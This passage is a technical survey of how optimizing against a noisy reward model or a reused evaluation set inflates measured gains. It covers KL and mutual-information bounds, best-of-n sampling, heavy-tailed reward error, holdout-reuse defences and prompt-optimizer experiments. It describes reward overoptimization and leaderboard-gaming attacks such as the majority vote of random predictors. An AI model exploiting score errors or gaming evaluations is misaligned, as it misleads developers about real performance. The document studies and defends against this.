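The proof rests on an inequality named after Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. For any function $h$ of the response, changing the average from one policy to the other and then applying Jensen's inequality to the logarithm gives

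$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{h}\big] \ge \ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[e^{h}\,\frac{\pi_0}{\pi}\right]$$
$$\ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[h - \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] - D.$$

Setting $h = \lambda\delta$ with $\lambda$ positive and using the sub-Gaussian condition leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta] \le \frac{D}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2D}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. Apart from the change of policy, the steps are the same as those that gave the ceiling of $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ for $K$ candidates, with $D$ in place of $\ln K$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses the same argument to bound how much the reward itself can rise during training.

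The inequality holds for all policies at once, with no probability of failure. It holds regardless of whether the optimizer reached the optimum, how often it reused the score, or why the developer stopped the run. The developer needs only a value for $\sigma$ and the final divergence, which training software can estimate by comparing the two policies' probabilities on sampled responses.

An optimizer can reach the bound exactly. The policy that maximizes a score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta \times \text{score}}$ and then normalizes, where $\beta$ depends on the penalty. If the score is pure Gaussian noise, this raises the average error by $\beta\sigma^2$ and produces a divergence $D$ of $\beta^2\sigma^2/2$, so the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ also equals $\beta\sigma^2$. Language model training commonly uses penalties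 of this kind, so the worst case is realistic.

Scheffé's bound is a special case of the KL bound. Suppose the features of the starting policy's responses are independent standard Gaussians, and the optimizer shifts their averages by a vector of length one without changing their spread. The divergence is then 1/2, so $\sqrt{2D} = 1$. The linear score's error on a response is the sum of the response's features weighted by the noise $Z$. This error is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma = \|Z\|$, so the KL bound is $\|Z\|$, the same as the largest error over all directions. Scheffé's method gives a 95% upper limit for $\|Z\|$ from theory, which is 11.2 for a hundred features. A developer who obtains the true reward for a sample of the starting policy's responses can estimate $\sigma$ directly, without assuming that the score is linear.

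### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest optimizer of this kind and involves no training. The starting policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The winner's curse occurs at every prompt, so averaging over more prompts doesn't reduce it. If the score is pure Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the response returned from 16 is no better on average than a single fresh response, but its score overrates it by an average of 1.77. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the formula for how often it outscores the fresh response, $n/(n+1)$, which is 94% for $n = 16$.

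The divergence of best-of-n sampling has a simple formula. Replace each score by its rank $v$ among the starting policy's responses, as a fraction between 0 and 1. For the starting policy $v$ is uniform, and the highest of $n$ uniform values has density $nv^{n-1}$. The divergence between the two is

$$D = \int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\ln\big(nv^{n-1}\big)\,dv = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 16$ it is 1.84, so when $\sigma = 1$ the average error is at most $\sqrt{2 \times 1.84} = 1.92$. The exact average error is 1.77, and the older bound, $\sqrt{2\ln 16}$, is 2.35.

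The formula is exact only if no two responses tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, show that it is an upper bound when the set of responses is finite, and they develop estimators of the true divergence. Mroueh extends the bound to more general rewards. The gap between the bound and the true divergence is large when a prompt has few possible answers. With two equally likely answers, best-of-16 almost always returns the one with the higher score, so the divergence is about $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula gives 1.84. *BoNBoN Alignment* argues that the formula is almost exact for long responses, each of which has a tiny probability.

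The bound is useful when the error is small compared with the score. Suppose the score has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 under the starting policy, and its error has $\sigma = 0.5$. Best-of-16 raises the average score by 1.77. At most $0.5 \times 1.92 = 0.96$ of that can be error, so the true reward rises by at least 0.81. If the error is Gaussian and independent of the true reward, it accounts for a quarter of the score's variance and therefore a quarter of the rise, so the true reward rises by 1.33. The guaranteed rise is smaller because the bound also covers errors that are always largest on the highest-scoring responses.

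Training can move a policy much further than best-of-n sampling does. At a divergence of 10, the bound allows an average error of up to $4.5\sigma$, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses per prompt to reach that divergence. Mroueh reports that in earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the predicted reward rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{D}$ under both methods, which is consistent with the bound.

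### When heavier tails defeat the bound

The scale $\sigma$ in the bound has to control the far tail of the error, not just match its standard deviation, and for some errors no finite $\sigma$ is large enough. The next table gives the average error of the returned response when the score is pure noise, for three kinds of noise, each with standard deviation 1. The chance that the noise exceeds a large value $x$ falls like $e^{-x^2/2}$ for Gaussian noise, like $e^{-x}$ for exponential noise, and like $1/x^3$ for the power law.

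| Responses per prompt | Divergence | Bound for $\sigma = 1$ | Gaussian | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 2.38 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.91 |

With exponential noise, the average error already exceeds the bound at 16 responses. A larger bound holds because such noise is sub-gamma, which means its tails are at worst exponential. Mroueh shows that the bound gains a term proportional to the divergence and becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2D} + cD$, where $c$ measures how slowly the tail falls. For this noise $\sigma = c = 1$, so the bound for 16 responses is 3.75. Mroueh treats heavier tails as an opportunity because they raise the limit on how much the reward can improve, but heavier tails in the error also raise the limit on how much the score can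 overstate that improvement.

With power-law noise, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\lambda\delta}]$ is infinite for every positive $\lambda$, and no bound on the average error that depends only on the divergence is possible. Suppose the new policy copies the starting policy except that, with a small probability $q$, it gives a response whose error exceeds some large $x$. If the starting policy gives such responses with probability $p$, the divergence is at most $q\ln(1/p)$, while the average error rises by at least about $qx$. With $p = 1/x^3$, $x = 1{,}000$ and $q = 0.0048$, the divergence is at most 0.1 and the average error is at least about 4.8. Raising $x$ to $1{,}000{,}000$ and lowering $q$ to 0.0024 keeps the divergence at most 0.1, but the average error is then at least about 2,400. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.1 allows an average error of at most 0.45.

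Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show what this means for training with a KL penalty. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward from the reward model while being no more useful than the starting policy. Loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful if the error is light-tailed. They adapted a discrete optimization method to search for extreme scores in existing reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. They note that heavy-tailed distributions are common in applications, so future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed error.

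A score confined to a fixed range can't have heavy tails, but the bound may still be too weak to help. If both the score and the true reward lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, and this range guarantees only $\sigma = 1$. The bound then exceeds 1, the largest possible error, once the divergence passes 0.5, which happens at four responses per prompt. Knowing that errors are rare helps only up to a point, because a policy can concentrate on them. If the score wrongly passes 1% of the starting policy's responses, a policy that gives only those responses has a divergence of $\ln 100 = 4.6$.

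The same calculation determines how much evidence a developer needs to support a value of $\sigma$. A policy with a divergence of 10 can consist entirely of responses that the starting policy gives once in 22,000 attempts. A developer who checks the true reward of 1,000 responses from the starting policy will probably see none of these, so 1,000 well-behaved errors do not justify the bound at that divergence.

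## Repeated use of the same evaluation data

An interval from held-out data doesn't need the assumptions about tails, linearity or distance that the bounds over all policies require, but it is valid only for a single use. When a held-out score influences what the searcher (an analyst or an optimizer) tries next, the next candidate depends on the held-out data, which have in effect become training data. Adaptive data analysis is the theory of how many questions chosen this way can be answered from one dataset before the answers become unreliable.

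### A majority vote of random guesses

If the yes/no labels of 1,000 test items are set by coin flips, every predictor has a true accuracy of 50%. An analyst could generate 100 predictors that guess at random, learn how accurate each one is on the 1,000 items, reverse the answers of every predictor that scored below 50%, and combine all 100 by majority vote. The vote would be about 60% accurate on those items but 50% accurate on new ones.

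The 60% follows from two averages. A random predictor's accuracy on 1,000 items has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{1000}$, or 1.58 percentage points. Reversing the bad predictors turns each deviation from 50% into its absolute value, which averages $\sqrt{2/\pi} = 0.80$ standard errors, or 1.26 points. Each predictor is then right on any one of these items with probability 51.26%. The predictors guessed separately, so on a given item the number of correct votes averages 51.26 with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is right with probability $\Phi(1.26/5) = 60\%$. For $k$ predictors and $n$ items the formula is

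$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac12 + \frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

If the searcher had fixed 101 predictors in advance, the best of them would score about 4 points too high on average, and Bonferroni intervals with a half-width of 5.5 points would cover all 101. Here the 101st predictor is the vote, and its score is 10 points too high. The gap between the two cases widens quickly as the searcher scores more predictors.

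| Random predictors scored | Average score of the best one | Average score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% |

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this procedure as an attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards, but the same thing can happen without bad intent. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training points, 10,000 held-out points and 10,000 attributes unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both parts and was not too small in either, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its held-out accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Cross-validation and the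 bootstrap would not have helped, because both would still have used the same data to pick the attributes and test the result.

### How much information the choice carries

Correcting for 101 candidates fails here for the same reason that correcting for eleven failed with the portfolio of trading strategies. The searcher would have built a different vote for every pattern of scores above and below 50%, and there are $2^{100}$ such patterns. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, measure this dependence directly. If every candidate's estimate has a sub-Gaussian error with scale $\sigma$, the bias of the selected estimate is at most

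$$\sigma\sqrt{2I},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, which measures how much the choice reveals about the noise.

The proof reuses the argument behind the KL bound, with datasets in place of responses. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the searcher chooses candidate $i$, and let $D_i$ be the divergence between the distribution of candidate $i$'s estimate on the datasets where it wins and its distribution on all datasets. The estimate's average error on the datasets where it wins is then at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D_i}$. Averaging over candidates, and using the fact that the square root is concave, gives

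$$\sum_i p_i\,\sigma\sqrt{2D_i} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\sum_i p_iD_i} \le \sigma\sqrt{2I}.$$

The last step holds because $I$ is the same average of divergences computed for all the estimates together, which can only be larger.

A choice among $K$ candidates carries at most $\ln K$ of information, so the bound is never worse than the earlier ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$. If the searcher chooses using independent data, $I = 0$ and there is no bias. In the example, the 100 decisions to reverse or keep a predictor carry at most $100\ln 2 \approx 69$, so the vote's score is at most 19 points too high on average. The actual average overestimate is 10 points. Both the bound and the actual overestimate grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

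The bound holds for any searcher and any number of rounds, but it limits only the average error and doesn't provide an interval. Using it also requires knowing $I$. Russo and Zou estimated $I$ for a standard variable-selection procedure by resampling the data. This is hardly possible for a trained policy, because training may produce a different policy on every resampled dataset.

The alternative is to limit $I$ by adding noise to every score before the searcher sees it. If the noise has $s$ times the variance of the score, each Gaussian answer adds at most $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/s) \le 1/(2s)$ to $I$. After $k$ answers, $I$ is at most $k/(2s)$, so the bias is at most $\sigma\sqrt{k/s}$. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{s}$, which equals the bias bound at $s = \sqrt{k}$, where both are $\sigma k^{1/4}$. Without noise, the error can grow like $\sigma\sqrt{k}$.

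For the 100 random predictors, $s = 10$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. The searcher then reverses the wrong predictors nearly as often as the right ones, and the vote's accuracy on the 1,000 items falls from 60% to 53%. The only restriction is that the searcher sees the data only through the noisy answers. Russo and Zou prove the $k^{1/4}$ rate for jointly Gaussian estimates.

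### The reusable holdout

Adding noise to every answer is wasteful if most answers give the searcher no new information. Thresholdout, the reusable holdout algorithm of Dwork and colleagues, uses a training set that the searcher may examine freely and a held-out set that only the algorithm can read. It compares each candidate's average scores on the two sets.

- If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little noise, the algorithm returns the training average.
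- If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average plus noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the 100 random predictors are scored on 1,000 training items and 1,000 held-out ones. A predictor's two scores differ by more than 4 points only about 7% of the time, so the searcher mostly sees training scores, which contain no information about the held-out labels. The searcher's vote scores close to 60% on the training set and close to 50% on the held-out set. Because this gap is large, the algorithm returns a figure near 50%.

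The proof relies on differential privacy, a guarantee that changing any one data point changes the probability of any output by at most a small factor. Anything a searcher computes from private answers is also private, so the proof doesn't require a description of the searcher's rule. Private answers contain too little information about individual items for the searcher to fit their noise. The held-out items must be independent draws from the same population, and each item's score must lie between 0 and 1. The number of queries can then be exponential in the number of held-out items $n$, but the number of queries that overfit must stay below roughly $n^2$.

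In the simulation with 10,000 useless attributes, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. When 20 attributes carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. But Dwork and colleagues set the noise and threshold lower than their proof requires, so the theorem doesn't cover these runs.

### The Ladder

A competition needs to report only the best score so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism reports a new accuracy, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$, only if it exceeds the previous best by more than $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

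The proof counts the candidates that the searcher could possibly submit. Accuracy can rise by $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times. To describe everything the searcher has seen, it is enough to list the rounds in which the score rose and the new values. After $k$ submissions, the number $N$ of candidates that could appear in any such history satisfies

$$\ln N \le \left(\frac1\eta + 2\right)\ln\frac{4k}{\eta}.$$

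The list of possible candidates is finite and fixed before anyone sees the data, so a simultaneous correction applies. The probability that any candidate has an estimation error above $\varepsilon$ is at most $2Ne^{-2\varepsilon^2n}$. If none does, the reported best score is within $\varepsilon + \eta$ of the truth. A smaller margin $\eta$ makes the reports more precise but allows more possible histories, which increases $N$. The choice of $\eta$ that best balances these effects gives an error of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which depends on $k$ only through its logarithm.

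The Ladder withstands the majority-vote attack because only about 5 of 100 random predictors set a new record, even with no margin, and the searcher learns nothing useful about the rest. Blum and Hardt used 4,000 labels to test a version that sets its own margin, about one standard error of the difference between two submissions. No guarantee has been proved for this version, but its error under attack was no larger than the best of $k$ random predictors would show, while the scoring used by the competition platform Kaggle ended up far from the truth. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking.

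The guarantee assumes that each ladder has only one searcher. If someone opens many accounts, the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

Blum and Hardt also offer the Ladder as an explanation of why reused test sets often cause little trouble. Researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are, in effect, following its rule. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) points to a meta-analysis of over a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. It also shows that Blum and Hardt's explanation weakens when a benchmark has several criteria.

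Suppose a searcher submits three models in turn, with error rates on two tasks of (10%, 90%), (40%, 40%) and (90%, 10%). The second model beats the first if the tasks count equally, and the third is best if only the second task counts. Each submission is therefore the best so far under some weighting, and the searcher learns its score. With a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size still grows only like $\ln k$. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant times $\ln k$, the required size grows like $\sqrt{k}$, as it does for arbitrary adaptive queries.

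Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with random routers, which send each prompt to one of two models, and then combined the routers by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw a router's task scores only if no earlier router had beaten it on every task. In the other, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. Averaged over the benchmarks, the 90th percentile of the gap between scores on reused and fresh data was 8.4 points in the first version and 4.1 in the second. The attacker's router ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials in the first version and 49% in the second. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

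### Intervals for stable selections

The reusable holdout and the Ladder control the error of a reported score. Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, use the same ideas to correct an ordinary confidence interval. A selection is $\eta$-stable (a different $\eta$ from the Ladder's margin) if there is a distribution over candidates, fixed without looking at the data, such that for nearly all datasets the selection makes any choice at most $e^\eta$ times as likely as that distribution does.

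If the analyst drew the candidate from the fixed distribution, the choice would be independent of the data, and an ordinary interval with error level $\alpha e^{-\eta}$ would miss with probability at most $\alpha e^{-\eta}$. Switching to the actual choice multiplies the probability of a miss by at most $e^\eta$, so

$$P(\mu_{\hat k} \notin C) \le e^\eta \cdot \alpha e^{-\eta} = \alpha,$$

plus a small allowance for the exceptional datasets. The correction is the same for every selection rule with the same stability, and the data points need not be independent of one another.

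Analysts can make the selection of a winner more stable by adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential) to each reading before taking the highest. For ten candidates with $\eta = 1$, and half of the 5% error rate reserved for exceptional datasets, the interval has a half-width of 2.60 standard errors, compared with 2.81 for Bonferroni. But the noise has a standard deviation of 8.6 standard errors. If one candidate is two standard errors better than the other nine, the noisy rule picks it about 14% of the time, compared with 67% without noise and 10% for a random guess.

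The noise does little harm when one candidate is far ahead. The theory guarantees that the noise leaves the winner unchanged 95% of the time if its lead is at least 56 standard errors, but with such a lead the zoom correction, which needs no noise, gives an interval almost as short as the ordinary one. Stability intervals are centred on the winner's reading, so they have the excess width that Perry and colleagues found in such intervals, although the correction takes only one line of arithmetic. Zrnic and Jordan also apply the stability correction to the lasso. In their simulations of choosing one of 50 to 200 variables using 50 observations, it chose better variables than data splitting, with intervals of about the same width.

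Stability can also cover several rounds, because the values of $\eta$ add up. A hundred choices with $\eta = 0.1$ each are together stable with $\eta = 10$, which gives a half-width of about 4.7 standard errors. However, the noise in each round must be ten times as large as for $\eta = 1$.

### Whether the noise costs more than the search gains

For a fixed accuracy, randomized methods can answer about $n^2$ adaptive queries on $n$ items, and no efficient method can answer many more. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a searcher with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic method fail after $n$ queries, up to logarithmic factors. The searcher knows the method, so it can list every dataset consistent with the answers so far. It picks each query so that any accurate answer rules out a constant fraction of the list.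 Once it has identified the data, it submits a query that fits their noise. Real searchers have limited computing power, and against them a deterministic method can extract random-looking noise from the data and again answer about $n^2$ queries, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

These rates leave out constants, which can be large. The next table gives the number of items the proofs require for every answer to be within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability.

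| Method | 101 queries | 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates fixed in advance | 1,700 | 3,500 |
| Fresh items for every query | 170,000 | 3.5 billion |
| Ladder (best score only) | 280,000 | 540,000 |
| Reusable holdout, budget of 10 | 55 million | 110 million |

The last two rows are worst cases. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use and that tighter ones are possible. Even so, for 101 queries, using fresh items for each query takes fewer items in total than either method of reuse.

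In practice, the noise can be larger than the improvements the searcher wants to detect. An engineer who compares prompts on 1,000 items may hope for a gain of one or two points, but protecting 100 adaptive queries requires noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. Reducing it to half a point requires 100,000 items. The Ladder adds no noise but hides any improvement smaller than its margin, so an engineer making a series of half-point improvements cannot tell which changes to keep. Research agents that received only this kind of feedback still obtained useful intervals in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026).

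The best remedy depends largely on the number of rounds, meaning how many times the answers to earlier queries shape later ones. According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026), Gaussian noise works well for many rounds, while splitting the data or using the reusable holdout works well for few rounds. The majority vote takes 101 queries but only two rounds, since the searcher can submit all the random predictors at once. Two separate sets of 1,700 items are therefore enough, one to score the 100 predictors and one to score the vote. An optimizer that changes its candidate after every score uses a new round for each query, so it would need 101 sets for 101 queries.

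## Experiments with optimizers that rewrite prompts and programs

Many language-model systems now improve by editing their own instructions. A model proposes a change, the system scores it on a small set of test items, and the change stays if the score goes up. The next proposal starts from the new instruction and is scored on the same items, so every generation reuses the evaluation data. The theory of reused data mostly describes worst cases, but three studies from 2026 measured what happens in ordinary loops of this kind.

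### What a keep-if-better loop measures

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied a simple prompt optimizer. In each of 20 generations, a language model sees the current instruction and four items it got wrong, and writes four rewrites. The system scores the rewrites on the same $n$ selection items as the current instruction. Under greedy acceptance, it adopts the best rewrite if it beats the current instruction.

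The measured gain of rewrite $k$ is its true gain plus two errors. All four rewrites share one of them, because the system compares them with the same current instruction on the same items. The other, with standard deviation $e$, belongs to the rewrite alone. If the true gains have standard deviation $s$, the measured gain of the best of $K$ rewrites is too high on average by

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K,$$

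where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables, or 1.03 for four rewrites. The shared error drops out because it averages zero on fresh items. Take $s = 7$ percentage points and a variance of 0.075 per item for the rewrite's own error, which are typical of these experiments. The bias is then 4.9 points with 16 selection items and 0.4 with 256.

The formula describes the best rewrite whether or not the system adopts it. When most rewrites are harmful, the bias is larger among those the system adopts. Suppose a single rewrite is truly one standard error worse than the current instruction. Its measured gain is correct on average, but when the system adopts it, the measured gain is on average 1.53 standard errors too high.

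Reusing the items has an opposite effect, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. An adopted instruction's score is usually inflated by luck on the selection items, and the luck remains when the items are reused. Later rewrites that don't inherit the same luck must beat that inflated score. Lock-in makes the loop more conservative, but it may also keep an instruction in place that won by chance.

In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items to check its quality. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. In a later analysis of ordinary loops with 16 items, the measured gains of changes adopted in the first generation were 9.1 points too high on average, and a version of the formula that allows for adoption predicted 9.0. The two agreed only on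 average; on one task, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0. Changes adopted against an already selected instruction overstated their gains by 5.2 points, well below the 9.7 expected with fresh items, which is consistent with lock-in.

### The pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang then wrote down five hypotheses and a design before starting 336 new runs. They used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types; in Banking77, it sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types; and in GSM8K, it solves grade-school maths problems. The 600 held-out items were new, and the failures shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the number of selection items affected only the scoring. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after launch, when 16 runs were complete, and list this as a deviation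 from their plan.

The next table gives results for greedy acceptance, averaged over eight runs and expressed in percentage points. The excess is the final instruction's score on the selection items minus its held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
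| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The excess was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell slightly. More selection items produced better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference on GSM8K.

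Hu and Tang also tried stricter adoption rules. Choose-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the selection items and adopts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. This is data splitting inside the loop, but the same items are reused in all 20 generations, so the guarantee covers only the first. The Bayesian rule estimates from earlier runs how good rewrites usually are, and adopts one only if its expected true gain is positive. If the errors were independent and true gains had mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the rule would require a measured gain above $-m\,e^2/s^2$, with $e$ now the standard error of the whole measured gain. For the later generations of the 1.5B model on TREC, the earlier runs gave $m = -9.4$ and $s = 7.1$ points. With a noise variance of 0.15 per item, the threshold is 17.5 points for 16 items and 1.1 points for 256.

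Neither rule beat greedy acceptance. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points lower in true accuracy (95% interval from 4.3 lower to 0.1 higher). Choose-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower (standard error 1.2), and its final selection scores were still 10 to 18 points too high. A standard significance test at the 5% level did worse on TREC because it rejected nearly every candidate. It ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance for the smaller model and 12.3 points below for the larger one.

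The same rules had looked useful when Hu and Tang replayed single decisions with fresh items each time. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it adopted a rewrite in 8% of decisions instead of 44%, though more than half of the rewrites it adopted were still harmful. In a real loop, lock-in may already reduce how often rewrites are adopted.

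One exploratory comparison supports this explanation. On TREC with 64 items, drawing a new selection set in every generation raised the number of adopted changes from 16 to 33 over three runs, but the true gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. A calculation shows how fresh items can hurt. Suppose every rewrite is truly 5 points worse than the current instruction, and the noise is as in the earlier example. With 16 fresh items per generation, greedy acceptance adopts a rewrite 59% of the time, so the instruction loses about 3 points per generation even though every adopted rewrite has a measured gain. With 256 items, the loss is about 0.3 points. Fresh items remove the bias from reuse, but they don't remove the winner's curse among the four rewrites or make harmful proposals rarer. The comparison covers only one setting, and in these early runs the failures shown to the model came from the selection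 items.

### Two published prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang applied the same held-out check to two optimizers built by other researchers. GEPA analyzes a program's failures, rewrites its instruction, and returns the version that scores best on a validation set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. Both reuse their validation items throughout. Qwen3.5-4B answered the questions, and a model with 27 billion parameters wrote the instructions. Each figure is an average over five runs, after 1,000 scored answers for GEPA and 24 trials for MIPROv2.

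| Optimizer and task | Measured gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Measured gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's measured gain on TREC with 16 items was about twice the real one. On those items, the final program's score was 14.1 points too high and the starting program's happened to be 5.5 points too low, and both errors inflated the gain. These figures don't cast doubt on the gains published in GEPA's paper, which reports accuracy on separate test sets.

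With only 16 validation items, GEPA's measured gains were unreliable, but its programs were no worse. A smaller validation set leaves more of the budget for search. After 2,250 scored answers on TREC, GEPA had found 91 programs with 16 items and 9 with 256, and the true gains were 18.5 and 19.0 points, respectively. MIPROv2 considered nearly the same instructions with either set size, and it chose better ones on TREC with 256 items.

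When GEPA started from a program that it had already optimized, little real improvement remained. With 16 items, it appeared to gain 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Wherever GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the best-of-$K$ formula predicts, because GEPA had already used the same items to select programs before the final choice.

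### Checking the result on 64 held-out items

Hu and Tang recommend a form of data splitting that does not change the optimization loop. The analyst sets aside some items that never influence a choice and scores only the starting and latest instructions on them. With 64 such items, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection items uses for its candidates. The next table compares the resulting estimates over 151 runs with 16 selection items, where the typical error is the root-mean-square error.

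| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the selection items | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Same, with each step shrunk for selection | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Gain on 16 held-out items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Gain on 64 held-out items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Gain on 128 held-out items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The shrinkage method uses the loop's own records to estimate how much of a rewrite's lead over its rivals is luck. It removes nearly all of the average bias but can't detect luck that all the candidates share, so its average error under greedy acceptance ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across settings. The held-out estimate avoids this problem but is noisy with only 64 items. Its typical error of 5.7 points implies an interval of roughly 11 points on either side, while the average true gain in these runs was 6.2 points. Showing that a typical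 gain is real takes a few hundred items. The held-out estimate also becomes biased if someone reruns the loop until the held-out result looks good.

Hu and Tang tested instructions for small models on tasks with exact answers, and did not examine agents or code. Twelve TREC questions in the held-out set also appeared in the remaining pool, but removing them did not change the main conclusions.

### Testing each change by betting

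*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that the system runs before adopting any change. The test compares the candidate instruction with the current one on the same items and keeps only the items that exactly one of them gets right. If the candidate is no better, it gets each of these items right with probability at most 1/2.

The test then bets on the candidate, starting with a wealth of 1. At each remaining item it stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of its wealth, so a win multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-\lambda$. The system adopts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 5\%$, and rejects it if the items run out first.

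The proof is short. If the candidate wins an item with probability $p \le 1/2$, whatever happened on earlier items, the wealth changes on average by a factor of

$$p(1+\lambda) + (1-p)(1-\lambda) = 1 + \lambda(2p-1) \le 1.$$

The expected wealth therefore never exceeds 1, and this remains true if betting stops the first time the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. The wealth at the stop is never negative, and it is at least $1/\alpha$ whenever the target is reached, so

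$$1 \ge \mathbb{E}[\text{wealth at the stop}] \ge \frac1\alpha\,P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha).$$

By Ville's inequality, the probability of adopting a candidate that is no better is at most $\alpha$, however often the system checks the interim results. The wealth when the test stops is an e-value.

PACE stakes half the wealth each time, which makes the test strict. Adoption requires at least eight wins without a loss, or ten with one loss. The wealth shrinks in the long run unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the items on which the two instructions differ. A candidate that fixes 12% of items and breaks 8% is a real improvement of 4 points, but it wins only 60% of the items on which the two differ. Even with unlimited items, the system would adopt it less than half the time.

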